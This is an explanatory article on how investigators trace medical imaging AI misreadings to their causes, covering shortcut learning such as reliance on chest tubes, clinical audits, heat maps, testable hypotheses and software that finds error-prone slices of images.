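# Finding out why a medical imaging model misread a case by testing hypotheses about its blind spots

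## What counts as the root cause of a misread image

Medical imaging models take a radiograph or other scan and return a judgement, usually a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Hospitals use them to move urgent cases up the queue and to give radiologists a second reading. The models misread some images, and the score alone does not show why. Root-cause investigation is the process of finding the reason. An investigator proposes a specific reason for the error, then gathers or makes images that could prove it wrong. If the reason holds up, the investigator traces it back to the model's training data.

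The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. A model gives a low score to a radiograph of an untreated pneumothorax, although it gives high scores to many others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist looked through the errors of such a model and noticed that a great many of the missed cases showed no chest tube. A chest tube drains air or fluid from around the lung. It is the usual treatment for a pneumothorax, not part of the disease. The model had apparently learned to base its score on the tube, so it did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on someone noticing the pneumothorax.

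### From pixels to a score

To a computer a radiograph is a grid of brightness values. An image classifier of the kind in this case, a neural network, passes the grid through many layers, each of which combines numbers from the layers before it using adjustable multipliers called weights. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger patterns. What comes out at the far end is a list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ, that summarises the image. The network takes a weighted sum of them,

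z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

and squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1 with the function s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights come from training. Developers supply images with labels ("pneumothorax", "no pneumothorax"), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the scores move towards the labels. This procedure does not distinguish a sign of disease from anything else that happens to go with the label. A chest tube is a crisp, bright line, while the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be very faint. If most of the images labelled pneumothorax also show a tube, putting a large weight on tubes is an easy way to get the labels right. A feature that a model relies on for this reason, although it is not a sign of the disease, is a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on software for detecting shortcuts, adds to the definition that the feature predicts well within the training data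 and becomes unreliable once the data change.

To turn a model's score into a positive or negative result, someone has to choose an operating point, the score above which the output counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. If 100 of 1,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax, and the model flags 85 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 85/100 = 0.85 and its specificity is 810/900 = 0.90. If the operating point is lowered, sensitivity can only rise or stay the same, and specificity can only fall or stay the same. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on an operating point. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

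The operating point, the score above which the model flags an image, matters to an investigator from the start. If the missed radiograph scored 0.48 and the hospital had set the threshold at 0.50, a slightly lower threshold would have caught it, and the miss may need no further explanation. A score of 0.03 is too far below the threshold for a small change to have caught it, so the miss probably needs another explanation.

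None of these measures, taken over all cases, would have exposed the chest-tube problem. Overall sensitivity is an average, weighted by how common each kind of case is. In the test images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a tube. If sensitivity were 0.95 with a tube and 0.45 without (invented figures), overall sensitivity would be 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.85, which looks respectable. In an emergency department where only one pneumothorax in ten has a tube yet, the same two sensitivities would average 0.50.

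A slice is a set of cases that share a property, such as all radiographs with a chest tube. A blind spot is a kind of case on which the model fails repeatedly without its overall score showing it. Hidden stratification means that a good average hides large differences in performance between unlabelled subsets. Without labels, these subsets are hard to find. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata available to developers. A hospital can sort its images by age, sex or scanner in minutes, but somebody usually has to look at the images to sort them by chest tube.

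### Errors, failure modes and right answers for bad reasons

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to err whenever certain conditions are present. In its example, an auditor reviewing a hip-fracture detector's mistakes noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints appeared too often. The auditor then labelled every such hip in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. Liu and colleagues still wanted further monitoring to confirm that the deformities caused a failure mode before anyone excluded such patients from the system's use.

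A correct output can also count as an error if the model plainly reached it by a flawed route, so an investigator who examines only wrong answers will miss some of the evidence. For example, a model may correctly flag a treated pneumothorax because it detects the chest tube, but the same reliance on the tube causes it to miss untreated patients, who don't have one. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, describes models that seemed to detect hip fractures but were exploiting facts about the patient and the care process. Their performance collapsed once researchers balanced those facts between the fractured and unfractured groups.

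A tube does make a pneumothorax more likely, and a radiologist would take it into account too. Whether the model's reliance on the tube is a fault depends on what the model is for. That reliance could be acceptable in a program that counts past pneumothoraces in an archive, but not in one meant to alert staff to a collapsed lung nobody has noticed.

### Three links, each with its own evidence

Hospitals have long used the phrase "root cause" for their own accidents. According to *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of surgical incidents at a Scottish teaching hospital, the literature defines it as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. For a misread image it helps to split that element into a chain of three links:

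- the dependence, meaning the image feature that the model's output responds to;
- the association in the training data that taught the model to respond to it;
- the clinical or data-collection practice that produced the association.

In the pneumothorax case, the model depends on the chest tube because training images labelled pneumothorax showed tubes more often than other images did. This association comes from clinical practice. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a tube and then take more radiographs to follow the lung, each of which can enter the archive under the same label.

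Each link needs its own evidence. Any large collection of radiographs contains countless associations, and a model may have learned very few of them, so counting how often an association occurs in the training data cannot establish that the model's output depends on it. That requires testing the model on suitable images. Proving the dependence also does not show where it came from. Many developers now start from a model that someone else has trained on a broad collection, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in such a model can pass into every task built on it. The association may therefore be in data that the developer has never seen.

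The practice needs separate evidence as well, because different practices can produce the same association. Tubes might accompany the label because of repeat imaging or because the labels are faulty. The radiographs in this case came from CXR14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health that was labelled by software from written reports. *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya, 2020) cites a review of the CXR14 images labelled "pulmonary emphysema", a lung disease. It found that 86% of them actually showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, because the software had not distinguished the two. If such software had recognised a pneumothorax more readily in reports that also mentioned a tube, the resulting association would look the same as one caused by repeat imaging, but the repair would be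 quite different.

By this standard, the evidence in the original case is uneven. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues established the failure mode: the model did markedly worse on pneumothoraces without tubes. That makes a dependence on the tube very plausible, but an untreated pneumothorax may also be smaller and harder to see, which could account for some of the gap. For the association, they knew what share of the pneumothoraces in the test set had tubes. To demonstrate it fully, they would also need the share among images without pneumothorax, and both shares from the training set. They reasonably relied on medical knowledge for the practice. CXR14 holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each, which is consistent with repeat imaging but doesn't prove it.

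For COVID-19 the practice is much better documented. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave and colleagues studied models trained on positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another, as many teams did early in the pandemic. Any difference between the sources, however trivial, then distinguished positive radiographs from negative ones. They attribute only part of the shortcut learning to this practice, because they found that shortcut learning could also occur with better-collected data. Correcting the practice therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stop relying on shortcuts.

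An investigator should trace a misread image back to the furthest cause that someone can act on. A developer can change how the next dataset is collected, while a hospital that bought the model may be able to change only which images it submits. The investigator also shouldn't expect a single chain of causes, since a model can depend on a tube, a side marker and the patient's posture at once. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *System-Focused Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* now uses the term "contributing factors" instead of "root causes". Patient Safety Solutions' *NHS Serious Incident Response Framework* (2022) reports that the NHS in England has also dropped the term "root cause analysis".

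*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses "root cause" in another sense, to mean the type of change in a hospital's data, which may be in how common the disease is, in what the images look like, or in both. Identifying the type of change helps explain why a model got worse after installation, but not why it misread a particular radiograph.

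### Root cause analysis, failure analysis, red-teaming and auditing

Root cause analysis in hospitals works backward from an event. Health care adopted the method from the study of industrial accidents, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires it after every serious harm to a patient. PSNet's *Root cause analysis*, a primer on AHRQ's patient-safety site, distinguishes active errors, made where a person meets the system, from latent errors, the hidden problems that make active ones more likely. A radiologist who trusts a low score and sends the patient home commits an active error. The model's reliance on chest tubes was a latent error, present since training. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues argue that root cause analysis has not made patients safer, because engineers designed it for equipment failures and manufacturing defects, while most harm to patients comes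 from human error. A model that misreads images is closer to defective equipment, so the objection is somewhat weaker here, at least until the chain of causes reaches clinical practice, where human error matters again.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts before anything has gone wrong. A team maps a process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and ranks the possible failures by risk. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* contains a worked example in which the AI system is one step in a clinical workflow. In that example, a faulty prediction has three possible causes: a hardware failure, improper input and a "non-robust model". The last category would cover the chest-tube problem without identifying it. But FMEA does give an investigator a list of possible causes prepared in advance, and a map of everything that happens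 to an image before the model receives it.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. The practice comes from cybersecurity, and *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, credits it with finding new failure modes that other safeguards might miss. Most of the medical work so far concerns language models. In one exercise the review describes, 20.1% of the responses contained inappropriate content, and indirect questions in an assertive tone were especially effective at provoking false statements. A red team succeeds once it finds a failure, which a root-cause investigation then has to explain. Because the team looks for the worst behaviour, its results are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Investigators should still try as hard to disprove a favourite explanation as a red team tries to make a model fail.

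Auditing is the broadest of these practices and can include the others. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes an engineering standard that defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software and the process behind it conform to rules, plans and specifications. An audit therefore needs criteria agreed beforehand and a written record. Root-cause investigation can do without the agreed criteria, but it should keep the written record, because a hypothesis written down before the test is much more credible than one remembered afterwards.

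### The medical algorithmic audit

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance to design an audit that a company could run on its own product before launch. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They preferred internal auditors because outside auditors often have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and read outputs, while companies keep the training data as a trade secret. But they admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are auditing.

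Liu and colleagues adapted the five stages to medicine and wrote them for hospitals as well as developers. In scoping, the auditor records what the system is for, what effect it should have on care, and which outcomes would be unacceptable. In mapping, the auditor identifies the people and resources the audit needs, describes the system and the clinical task around it, and carries out the first part of an FMEA. In artifact collection, the auditor gathers the datasets and their descriptions, the model or access to it, and earlier evaluations. After the testing stage comes reflection, in which the auditor weighs the results against the intended use and decides whether the system can stay in service, and under what conditions.

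The testing stage has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, the auditor systematically reviews false positives and false negatives, preferably alongside correct cases, to find what the errors have in common. Subgroup testing compares the model's performance across groups of cases. Some groups are standard (age, sex, hospital), some are chosen because clinicians expect problems there, and some are based on the errors already found. In adversarial testing, the auditor changes the input or collects unusually difficult cases to see how the model performs at its worst.

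These steps bring an investigator close to a root cause, but Liu and colleagues deliberately stop short of one. They write that subgroup analysis does not test hypotheses, because the groups are small and the comparisons many, so some differences will appear by chance. Any pattern needs confirming in a large enough sample. They mention root cause analysis only as an additional measure at the reflection stage, to work out whether errors arose because people used the system for an unintended purpose. They also give access to the full training data a low priority, because they think errors on the training set have little to do with errors in use and a good written description of the data is usually enough. That is sensible for finding failure modes but not for tracing one to its source, since nobody can count chest tubes in a description that never mentions them. An outside investigator with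 black-box access may show convincingly that the output depends on the tube and still have to leave the rest of the causal chain to the developer.

### The order of an investigation

1. Confirm the error. Check that the diagnosis used as the standard is right, that the model received the image intact, and which score and operating point produced the verdict.
2. Look for company. Read other errors and correct cases, by eye or with software, to see whether the misreading belongs to a failure mode.
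3. State a hypothesis that could fail: which feature, in which direction, and by roughly how much it should move the score or the error rate.
4. Fix the test in advance and run it on cases that played no part in suggesting the idea. This is the confirmatory test. The cases may be real images chosen for the purpose, real images with a mark covered, removed or added, or counterfactual images, in which a generative model changes one thing and is meant to leave the rest alone.
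5. Rule out confounders, factors linked both to the suspected feature and to the error, such as the size of the pneumothorax.
6. Trace a confirmed dependence to the training data by counting, and then to the practice behind the count by asking the people who took, labelled and assembled the images.
7. Correct whatever link is within reach, repeat the test on the corrected system, and report the hypotheses that failed along with the one that held.

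## Confirming the error and forming a hypothesis

An apparent misreading often has a cause unrelated to what the model learned. The hospital may have sent the wrong image, or the diagnosis the model was judged against may be wrong. An investigator who doesn't rule these out can spend weeks testing a theory about chest tubes when a routing fault explains the case. The investigator therefore starts with five checks on the case, and forms a hypothesis about the model only if they confirm the error.

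### Five checks on one case

The investigator starts by running the same file through the same version of the model and comparing the new score with the recorded one. If they match, the model consistently produces that output for that file. A difference in the fourth decimal place usually arises because a different computer chip rounds differently. A clearly different score points to a change in the software or the file, or to a clerical slip such as a result copied from another patient. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) list software and hardware upgrades among the reasons a tool can begin to fail long after installation, in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*. If the vendor has withdrawn the old version, the investigator can still study the new one, but finding a shortcut there doesn't prove that the old version had it.

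The next thing to check is the reference diagnosis. For many radiographs this is the radiologist's report, and radiologists make mistakes. Medical Xpress' *AI can help rule out abnormal pathology on chest X-rays* (2024) shows a radiograph of a 30-year-old woman with enlarged lymph nodes at the root of the lung. The AI tool detected them but the radiologist's report did not mention them, so a comparison against the report would have counted a false positive. In another of its examples, both the tool and the radiologist missed a broken rib, which the same comparison would have counted as a true negative.

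A good reference draws on evidence beyond the disputed radiograph. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a hip-fracture detector against a combination of radiology reports, later CT and MRI scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 91.4% of the fractures, and surgery confirms a diagnosis about as well as anything can. Timing matters for conditions that change quickly, since a small pneumothorax can form or disappear between the radiograph and the CT scan. It also matters whether the radiologist saw the model's answer before writing the report. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that doctors may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of a radiograph, so a report written with the model's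 mark on the screen may repeat the model's error. If the reference holds up, the investigator can rule out that the model was right.

The third check is on the input. An image passes through several programs between the scanner and the model. One of them may select the side view instead of the frontal one, or last year's radiograph. Another may crop off the top of the lung, or shrink the image until a faint line disappears. In the hip-fracture system, software first located each hip on a pelvic radiograph and cut it out. A cut in the wrong place could hide a fracture that the classifier would otherwise have recognised. Liu and colleagues ask for a diagram of this path, including every transformation of the image and every rule for discarding images. The most direct test is to save the grid of numbers just before it enters the model and display it as a picture. If a radiologist can see the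 disease on it, transmission and processing are unlikely to be at fault. Hospitals can also screen their images automatically. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a set of tools for this, which the AIX-COVNET Collaboration developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

Then the investigator compares the score with the operating point. Medical Xpress shows a tumour that the tool missed at a threshold labelled 98.0% but caught at 99.0% and 99.9%. The labels evidently refer to the sensitivity each threshold was meant to reach, so higher percentages mean lower cut-offs. The choice of the 98.0% setting caused that miss as much as the model did. Vendors often make this choice. For example, RSNA published accuracy curves for four commercial chest tools, and the operating points marked on them were the manufacturers' own. If the score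 fell just below the threshold, a small effect would be enough to explain the error, though a shortcut may still have produced that effect.

The last check is whether the case lies within the tool's intended use. One of the four tools is not designed to detect pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) on anteroposterior radiographs, the view usually taken of patients too ill to stand, so a missed effusion on such a film is to be expected. The hip-fracture detector was likewise not meant for hips with metal implants. According to Stogiannos and colleagues, many manufacturers still don't publish their intended-use statements, so an investigator may have to ask for one. Use outside the approved purpose isn't necessarily bad. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes the tool in the tumour example as off-label in that study, where it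 made no more critical misses than radiologists did. But when a case falls outside the intended use, it is more useful to investigate how the hospital came to submit the image than to look for a fault in the model.

### A low score that was not an error

*When the Diaphragm Deceives* (Miravent, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an 87-year-old man who arrived breathless at a small Portuguese emergency service with no radiologist on site. Commercial software, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, marked pleural effusion on both sides, scoring the left 97% and the right 77%. The fluid on the left had the typical curved upper edge, but the fluid on the right lay beneath the lung and looked more like a raised diaphragm. Miravent and colleagues propose that this unusual position lowered the score on the right because such systems learn mainly from effusions with the curved edge.

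The reference standard is reasonably good. A radiographer confirmed the fluid by ultrasound, for which the paper cites sensitivities of 92–100%, compared with figures as low as 47–60% for radiographs of patients lying down. The software made no error at its operating point. It flagged the right side, so 77% was above its threshold, and both answers were correct. Only the gap between the two positive scores still needs explaining.

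Either the position or the amount of fluid may explain that gap. The radiograph appeared to show less fluid on the right, and a smaller effusion would probably score lower wherever it was. Ultrasound suggested there was more fluid on the right than the radiograph had shown, but the team estimated the volume only by eye. Their explanation is plausible but untested.

The same radiograph contains a better candidate for an error. The software also flagged consolidation, meaning lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, with a score of 44%, but Miravent and colleagues found no focal consolidation when they read the film. (The product has a separate threshold for each finding, so a score below 50% can count as positive.) They suggest that the software was responding to lung compressed by the effusion. A CT scan might have settled the question, but the patient refused transfer to a larger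 hospital and went home. Without a reference standard, nobody can confirm that the flag was a false positive.

### Reading errors beside correct cases

An investigator can learn little about the cause of an error from a single confirmed case. A missed radiograph might show a rotated patient, a monitoring lead and a letter L in the corner, any of which could have caused the error. Collecting more errors helps to narrow down the possible causes. Imaging Technology News describes a study in which Batra and colleagues ran a commercial tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs on 3,003 chest CT scans from a Dallas hospital. A language-processing program picked out the scans that radiologists had reported as positive, and the team identified various explanations for the tool's false positives and false negatives. Stogiannos and colleagues cite a review in which more than 75% of studies of medical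 imaging AI reported no analysis of failures.

Errors mean little without correct cases to compare them with. Suppose that 12 of 20 missed pneumothoraces show monitoring leads, but so do 60 of 100 that the model caught. The proportion is 60% in both groups, so the comparison gives no reason to blame the leads. The reviewer should compare cases with the same diagnosis, so missed pneumothoraces are compared with detected ones and false alarms with healthy lungs that the model cleared. Otherwise the comparison will mostly show how sick patients differ from healthy ones.

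Radiologists can also read the images without knowing the answer. If they miss the disease too, the most likely explanation for the model's error is that the disease is hard to see. In *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, Reddy describes a model that wrongly reports mild fluid in the lungs on a blurred radiograph with low lung volumes, a mistake a human reader could reasonably have made. He contrasts this with a case in which the model correctly detected a pneumothorax but seems to have responded to a rib or a device.

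Almost any reviewer who studies errors for long enough will find a pattern, and someone who defines subtypes after seeing the results can unintentionally fit them to the errors. A clinician therefore defines the subtypes that matter, such as small and large pneumothoraces or fractures by location, before looking at the results. The definitions must be exact enough that another clinician would sort the images the same way.

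Still, the most interesting feature is often one that nobody put on the list. When a reviewer spots such a feature, the next step is to label it in the whole test set, including the cases the model read correctly, to find out how often the model errs when the feature is present. Ten errors with a skin fold are alarming if the set contains 12 folds but unremarkable if it contains 900. The person labelling the images shouldn't know which cases the model got wrong, because that knowledge would make them more likely to see a fold in a doubtful case. Software can suggest groups of similar errors, but a person still has to decide what they have in common.

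### Choosing what to label first

Labelling takes expert time, so a team has to choose which suspicions to pursue. Failure modes and effects analysis offers a crude tool for this, the risk priority number. For each possible failure the team scores severity (how bad the consequences would be), occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how well existing safeguards would catch it before it did harm). It then combines the scores, in engineering usually by multiplying them:

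risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

The multiplication only makes sense if a high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch. Teams should write this definition down, because Liu and colleagues at one point use a high score to mean that the failure is easy to catch.

In the hip-fracture audit, the auditors scored severity from 1 (minor, with no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (catastrophic, with possible injury or death), and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They did not score detection because hardly any of the failures would have been easy to catch in the existing workflow, so nearly all would have received the same score.

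The number ranks risks by urgency and gives the next audit a baseline, but it does not measure safety. A missed fracture that could kill a patient but happens at most twice a year has a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 1. A harmless false alarm that happens several times a day has a severity of 1 and an occurrence of 4. Both come to 4, although no hospital would regard them as equally safe. The scores are also subjective rankings, so a risk of 8 isn't twice a risk of 4, and a failure that nobody thought of has no number. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues advise against setting a value below which a risk counts as acceptable.

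An investigator can use the ranking to decide whether to spend a week labelling chest tubes or side markers. The occurrence scores start as guesses, and the team should revise them after counting real errors.

### The hip-fracture audit

The best published example of these methods is the audit of the hip-fracture detector, led by Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who also led the chest-tube study. The model was a 172-layer network trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia on 45,786 images of single hips, 11% of which had a fracture. For the main test, the team chose 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from emergency department patients.

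The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists taken together. At an operating point of 0.62, it found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the other hips, outperforming every doctor in the study on both measures. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the doctors because the main analysis counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a negative answer. When the team counted every suspicion of a fracture as positive, the doctors' AUC rose to 0.985.

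Then the team tested the model, unchanged, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC stayed high at 0.980, but sensitivity at the same operating point fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the model missed ten of the 40 fractures. Lowering the operating point to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to about 97%, with only one fracture missed, but produced five false alarms among the 41 healthy hips. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the new threshold using the same hips. The model still ranked fractured hips above healthy ones, but many of its scores had dropped. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the system would be clinically unusable at Stanford without a new, local operating point. They did not establish why the scores dropped.

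This complicates the check on a single case. A score of 0.01 was higher than the scores of most healthy hips at Stanford, but a fracture there with that score would look like a miss by a wide margin when compared only with the threshold, and an investigator might go looking for whatever had hidden it. When a hospital starts using a model developed elsewhere, the investigator should compare a suspicious score with both the threshold and the scores of other local cases.

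In the Adelaide test, the model made ten errors in 400 cases, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. (The article's text has "nine false negatives and one false negative", but a specificity of 99.5% among 200 unfractured hips means one false positive.) A radiologist on the team had already defined the fracture subtypes, including four degrees of displacement (how far the broken pieces had moved apart). These definitions refer to the cortex, the hard outer layer of the bone.

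| Displacement | Definition | Fractures | AUC, model | AUC, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | no step in the cortex, or a minimal one | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild | up to the width of the cortex | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate | up to half the width of the bone | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe | more than half the width of the bone | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

Among the subgroups defined by fracture type, age or sex, the radiologists outperformed the model only on subtle fractures, and there were just nine of those. Nothing on the prepared list looked like a serious blind spot.

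The review of individual errors found that the model had misread three of six abnormal hips, giving the 50% error rate. These hips had severe deformities of the femoral head or Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone. From the way the paper divides up the errors, the three must have been two missed fractures and the one false alarm. Any hypothesis has to account for both kinds of error, because a feature that only pushed the score up would not produce misses. Abnormal bone seems to have made the model unreliable in both directions, but six hips are very little evidence.

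Another six errors were missed fractures with no obvious feature in common. The remaining error surprised the team because the model had missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would find easy to see. They had only a tentative explanation, based on a heat map.

The subgroup results also give a rough idea of how far off the model was. If this fracture was labelled moderate or severe, very few healthy hips can have scored higher, because the AUC for that group rounds to 1.000. The fracture must have scored above at least 192 of the 200 healthy hips, so a lower operating point would have caught it with only a handful of false alarms. It would still be odd that such an obvious fracture scored below 0.62 when less obvious ones scored above it, but the model would have been much closer to the right answer than "missed" suggests.

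### What heat maps can suggest

To look for clues, the auditors used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that seem to have contributed to the score. Their method, Grad-CAM, uses one of the network's late layers. Each channel of that layer is a coarse grid, Aₖ, recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. The method calculates how much the model's output z for the disease would rise if the values in the grid rose slightly, and averages this over all positions to get a weight aₖ. The heat map is then

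H = max(0, a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + … + aₙAₙ),

calculated at each position, enlarged to the size of the radiograph and laid over it in colour.

In the hip audit, the maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the femur. This edge is part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists trace on the film and that a fracture often breaks. The maps rarely highlighted the outer edge, even where it was clearly broken and the model had correctly reported a fracture. In the displaced fracture that the model missed, the outer edge was plainly disrupted, but the inner edge could look like an intact curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggested that displaced pieces might sometimes line up into a false Shenton's line, causing the model to classify the hip as healthy, but added that one error could not establish this.

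The heat map was useful here because it suggested a testable explanation for a baffling error. Someone could test it by collecting displaced fractures with and without a false line and comparing the scores. The heat map alone could not show whether the explanation was correct, for several reasons.

A heat map shows which location mattered but not what about it mattered. A warm patch over the top of a lung may cover the edge of the lung, a chest tube and a rib, and a viewer who already suspects the tube will attribute the patch to it. The formula also relies on the effect of very small changes, so it doesn't measure how far the score would fall if the tube were gone. Measuring that requires an image without the tube.

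Missed cases are also harder to investigate because the max(0, …) in the formula discards everything that pushed the score down. For a missed fracture, an ordinary Grad-CAM map highlights the weak evidence for a fracture and leaves out the evidence against it, which is what the investigator wants to know. A cold area also doesn't prove that the model ignored that part of the image. The auditors found the cold outer edge worrying, but they warned that such maps have known failings.

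Maps in commercial products need extra care because the user may not know what the colours measure. Miravent and colleagues describe the warm colours in the Lunit software as a higher "contribution or predicted probability". A map of contributions at least attempts to explain the score, whereas a map of probabilities just repeats the score for each part of the image. Their map was cooler over the right lung base than over the left. If the colours show probability, this difference adds nothing to the 77% and 97% already on the screen.

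### Writing a hypothesis that can fail

A recent false alarm shows that an explanation can sound convincing and still be of little use to an investigator. The vendor RT Medical describes the case on its blog, retelling a report by the cardiologist Fulvio Cacciapuoti and colleagues in *Emergency Radiology*. An 81-year-old man had just received a pacemaker on his left side, and AI software marked a pneumothorax at the top of his right lung. His doctors doubted it because a pneumothorax caused by this procedure normally appears on the side where the needle went in. They ordered more imaging, which showed no pneumothorax.

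RT Medical's explanation is that the software had no information about the procedure, which is probably true. Murphy, in *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, quotes researchers who say that current tools take neither clinical context nor earlier images as input. But such a tool lacks the patient's history for every radiograph, including those it reads correctly. The missing history therefore explains why the software could not discount the finding as a doctor would, but not why this lung scored high enough for an alarm when most healthy lungs don't. To explain the high score, the investigator needs to find something present in this image and absent from most others.

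There are plenty of candidates. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists rib edges, air-filled spaces in diseased lung, tubes and skin folds among the known sources of false pneumothorax findings. RT Medical adds the edge of the shoulder blade and points out that radiographs after such procedures are usually portable ones, with the patient half lying down. Each candidate predicts something different about other patients:

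| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| A skin fold imitates the edge of the lung | More false alarms on sides with a fold, whether or not the patient has a pacemaker |
| The half-lying view makes the model unreliable | More false alarms in that view, even on sides without a fold |
| The edge of a rib or shoulder blade imitates the edge of the lung | The mark follows the bone from image to image, in standing patients too |
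| Air-filled spaces in diseased lung look like a pneumothorax | False alarms mostly in patients whose CT scans show such spaces |
| The pacemaker or its leads raise the score | Higher scores after implantation than before it in the same patients |

It's also possible that nothing much distinguishes this image. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, a study of radiographs of patients lying down, the software wrongly flagged 19 of 340 sides of the chest (5.6%) that had no pneumothorax on CT. At that rate, a hospital that takes many such films will see false alarms every week, and several small influences may have combined to produce this one. The software also missed small pneumothoraces more often, with a sensitivity of 97.4% for those more than 35 mm deep and 44.9% for smaller ones. Anyone who suspects that a pneumothorax was missed because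 there was no chest tube therefore needs to check first whether its size explains the miss.

Suppose that the investigator finds a skin fold on the right side of the pacemaker patient's radiograph and decides to pursue it. "The model was confused by a skin fold" is too vague to test. A usable version might read as follows, with invented figures:

> On chest radiographs taken half lying down, a skin fold across the top of a lung without a pneumothorax raises this model's pneumothorax score. At the hospital's operating point, the model will wrongly flag at least 15% of sides of the chest with a fold and about 5% of similar sides without one. Same-day CT will serve as the reference. The hypothesis fails if the difference, allowing for chance, is clearly smaller than 10 percentage points, or if it disappears when we compare patients of similar age and with similar lung disease.

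The feature is specific enough for two people to label it the same way. The hypothesis gives a direction, so a finding that folds lower the score would count against it. The size matters because a real effect may still be too small to explain the error. If clear lungs usually score 0.05 and the operating point is 0.50, a fold that adds 0.02 did not cause the alarm by itself, even if it adds that amount every time. The text includes age and lung disease because they may be confounders, since older patients may have both looser skin and more damaged lungs.

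The statement also allows for an undecided result. If the measured difference is 9 points but could easily have come out anywhere between 2 and 16 by chance, the investigator has neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis and needs more cases.

Vague explanations can often be made testable by adding detail. The claim that an "atypical" image misled the model is almost impossible to disprove, since nearly any misread image is unusual in some respect. Miravent and colleagues' idea about fluid under the lung can be tested by comparing effusions of equal volume. Those beneath the lung should score at least, say, 10 points lower than those with a curved upper edge. If the gap disappears when the volumes match, the fluid's position did not lower the score.

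## Searching for blind spots with software

A radiologist can compare a few hundred errors with correct cases, but a large test set contains tens of thousands of images. In slice discovery, software finds groups of similar images on which the model often errs. A person then looks for what the images in each group have in common and forms a hypothesis to test.

### From images to a hypothesis

The software first represents each image as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images get similar lists. A classifier already produces one, the numbers h₁ to hₙ from which it calculates its score. An investigator without access to these numbers can use a separate model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give similar vectors to a picture and a text describing it. The images should come from outside the training set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025)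 points out that a deep network usually fits its training images almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to group.

Next comes the grouping. Domino, a method from 2022 on which several others build, fits a Gaussian mixture model. This treats the vectors as overlapping clouds and estimates the centre and spread of each cloud. Clouds based on the vectors alone would reflect only what the images look like, so Domino also uses the label and the classifier's output. It looks for the groups that maximise

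L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

where uᵢ is the vector of image i, yᵢ its label, ŷᵢ the classifier's output and Sⱼ the j-th group. An image adds more to the total when some group makes its appearance, label and output all likely. The number γ sets the balance. At γ = 0 only appearance counts, while a high γ gives groups whose images share the same kind of error but may look less alike.

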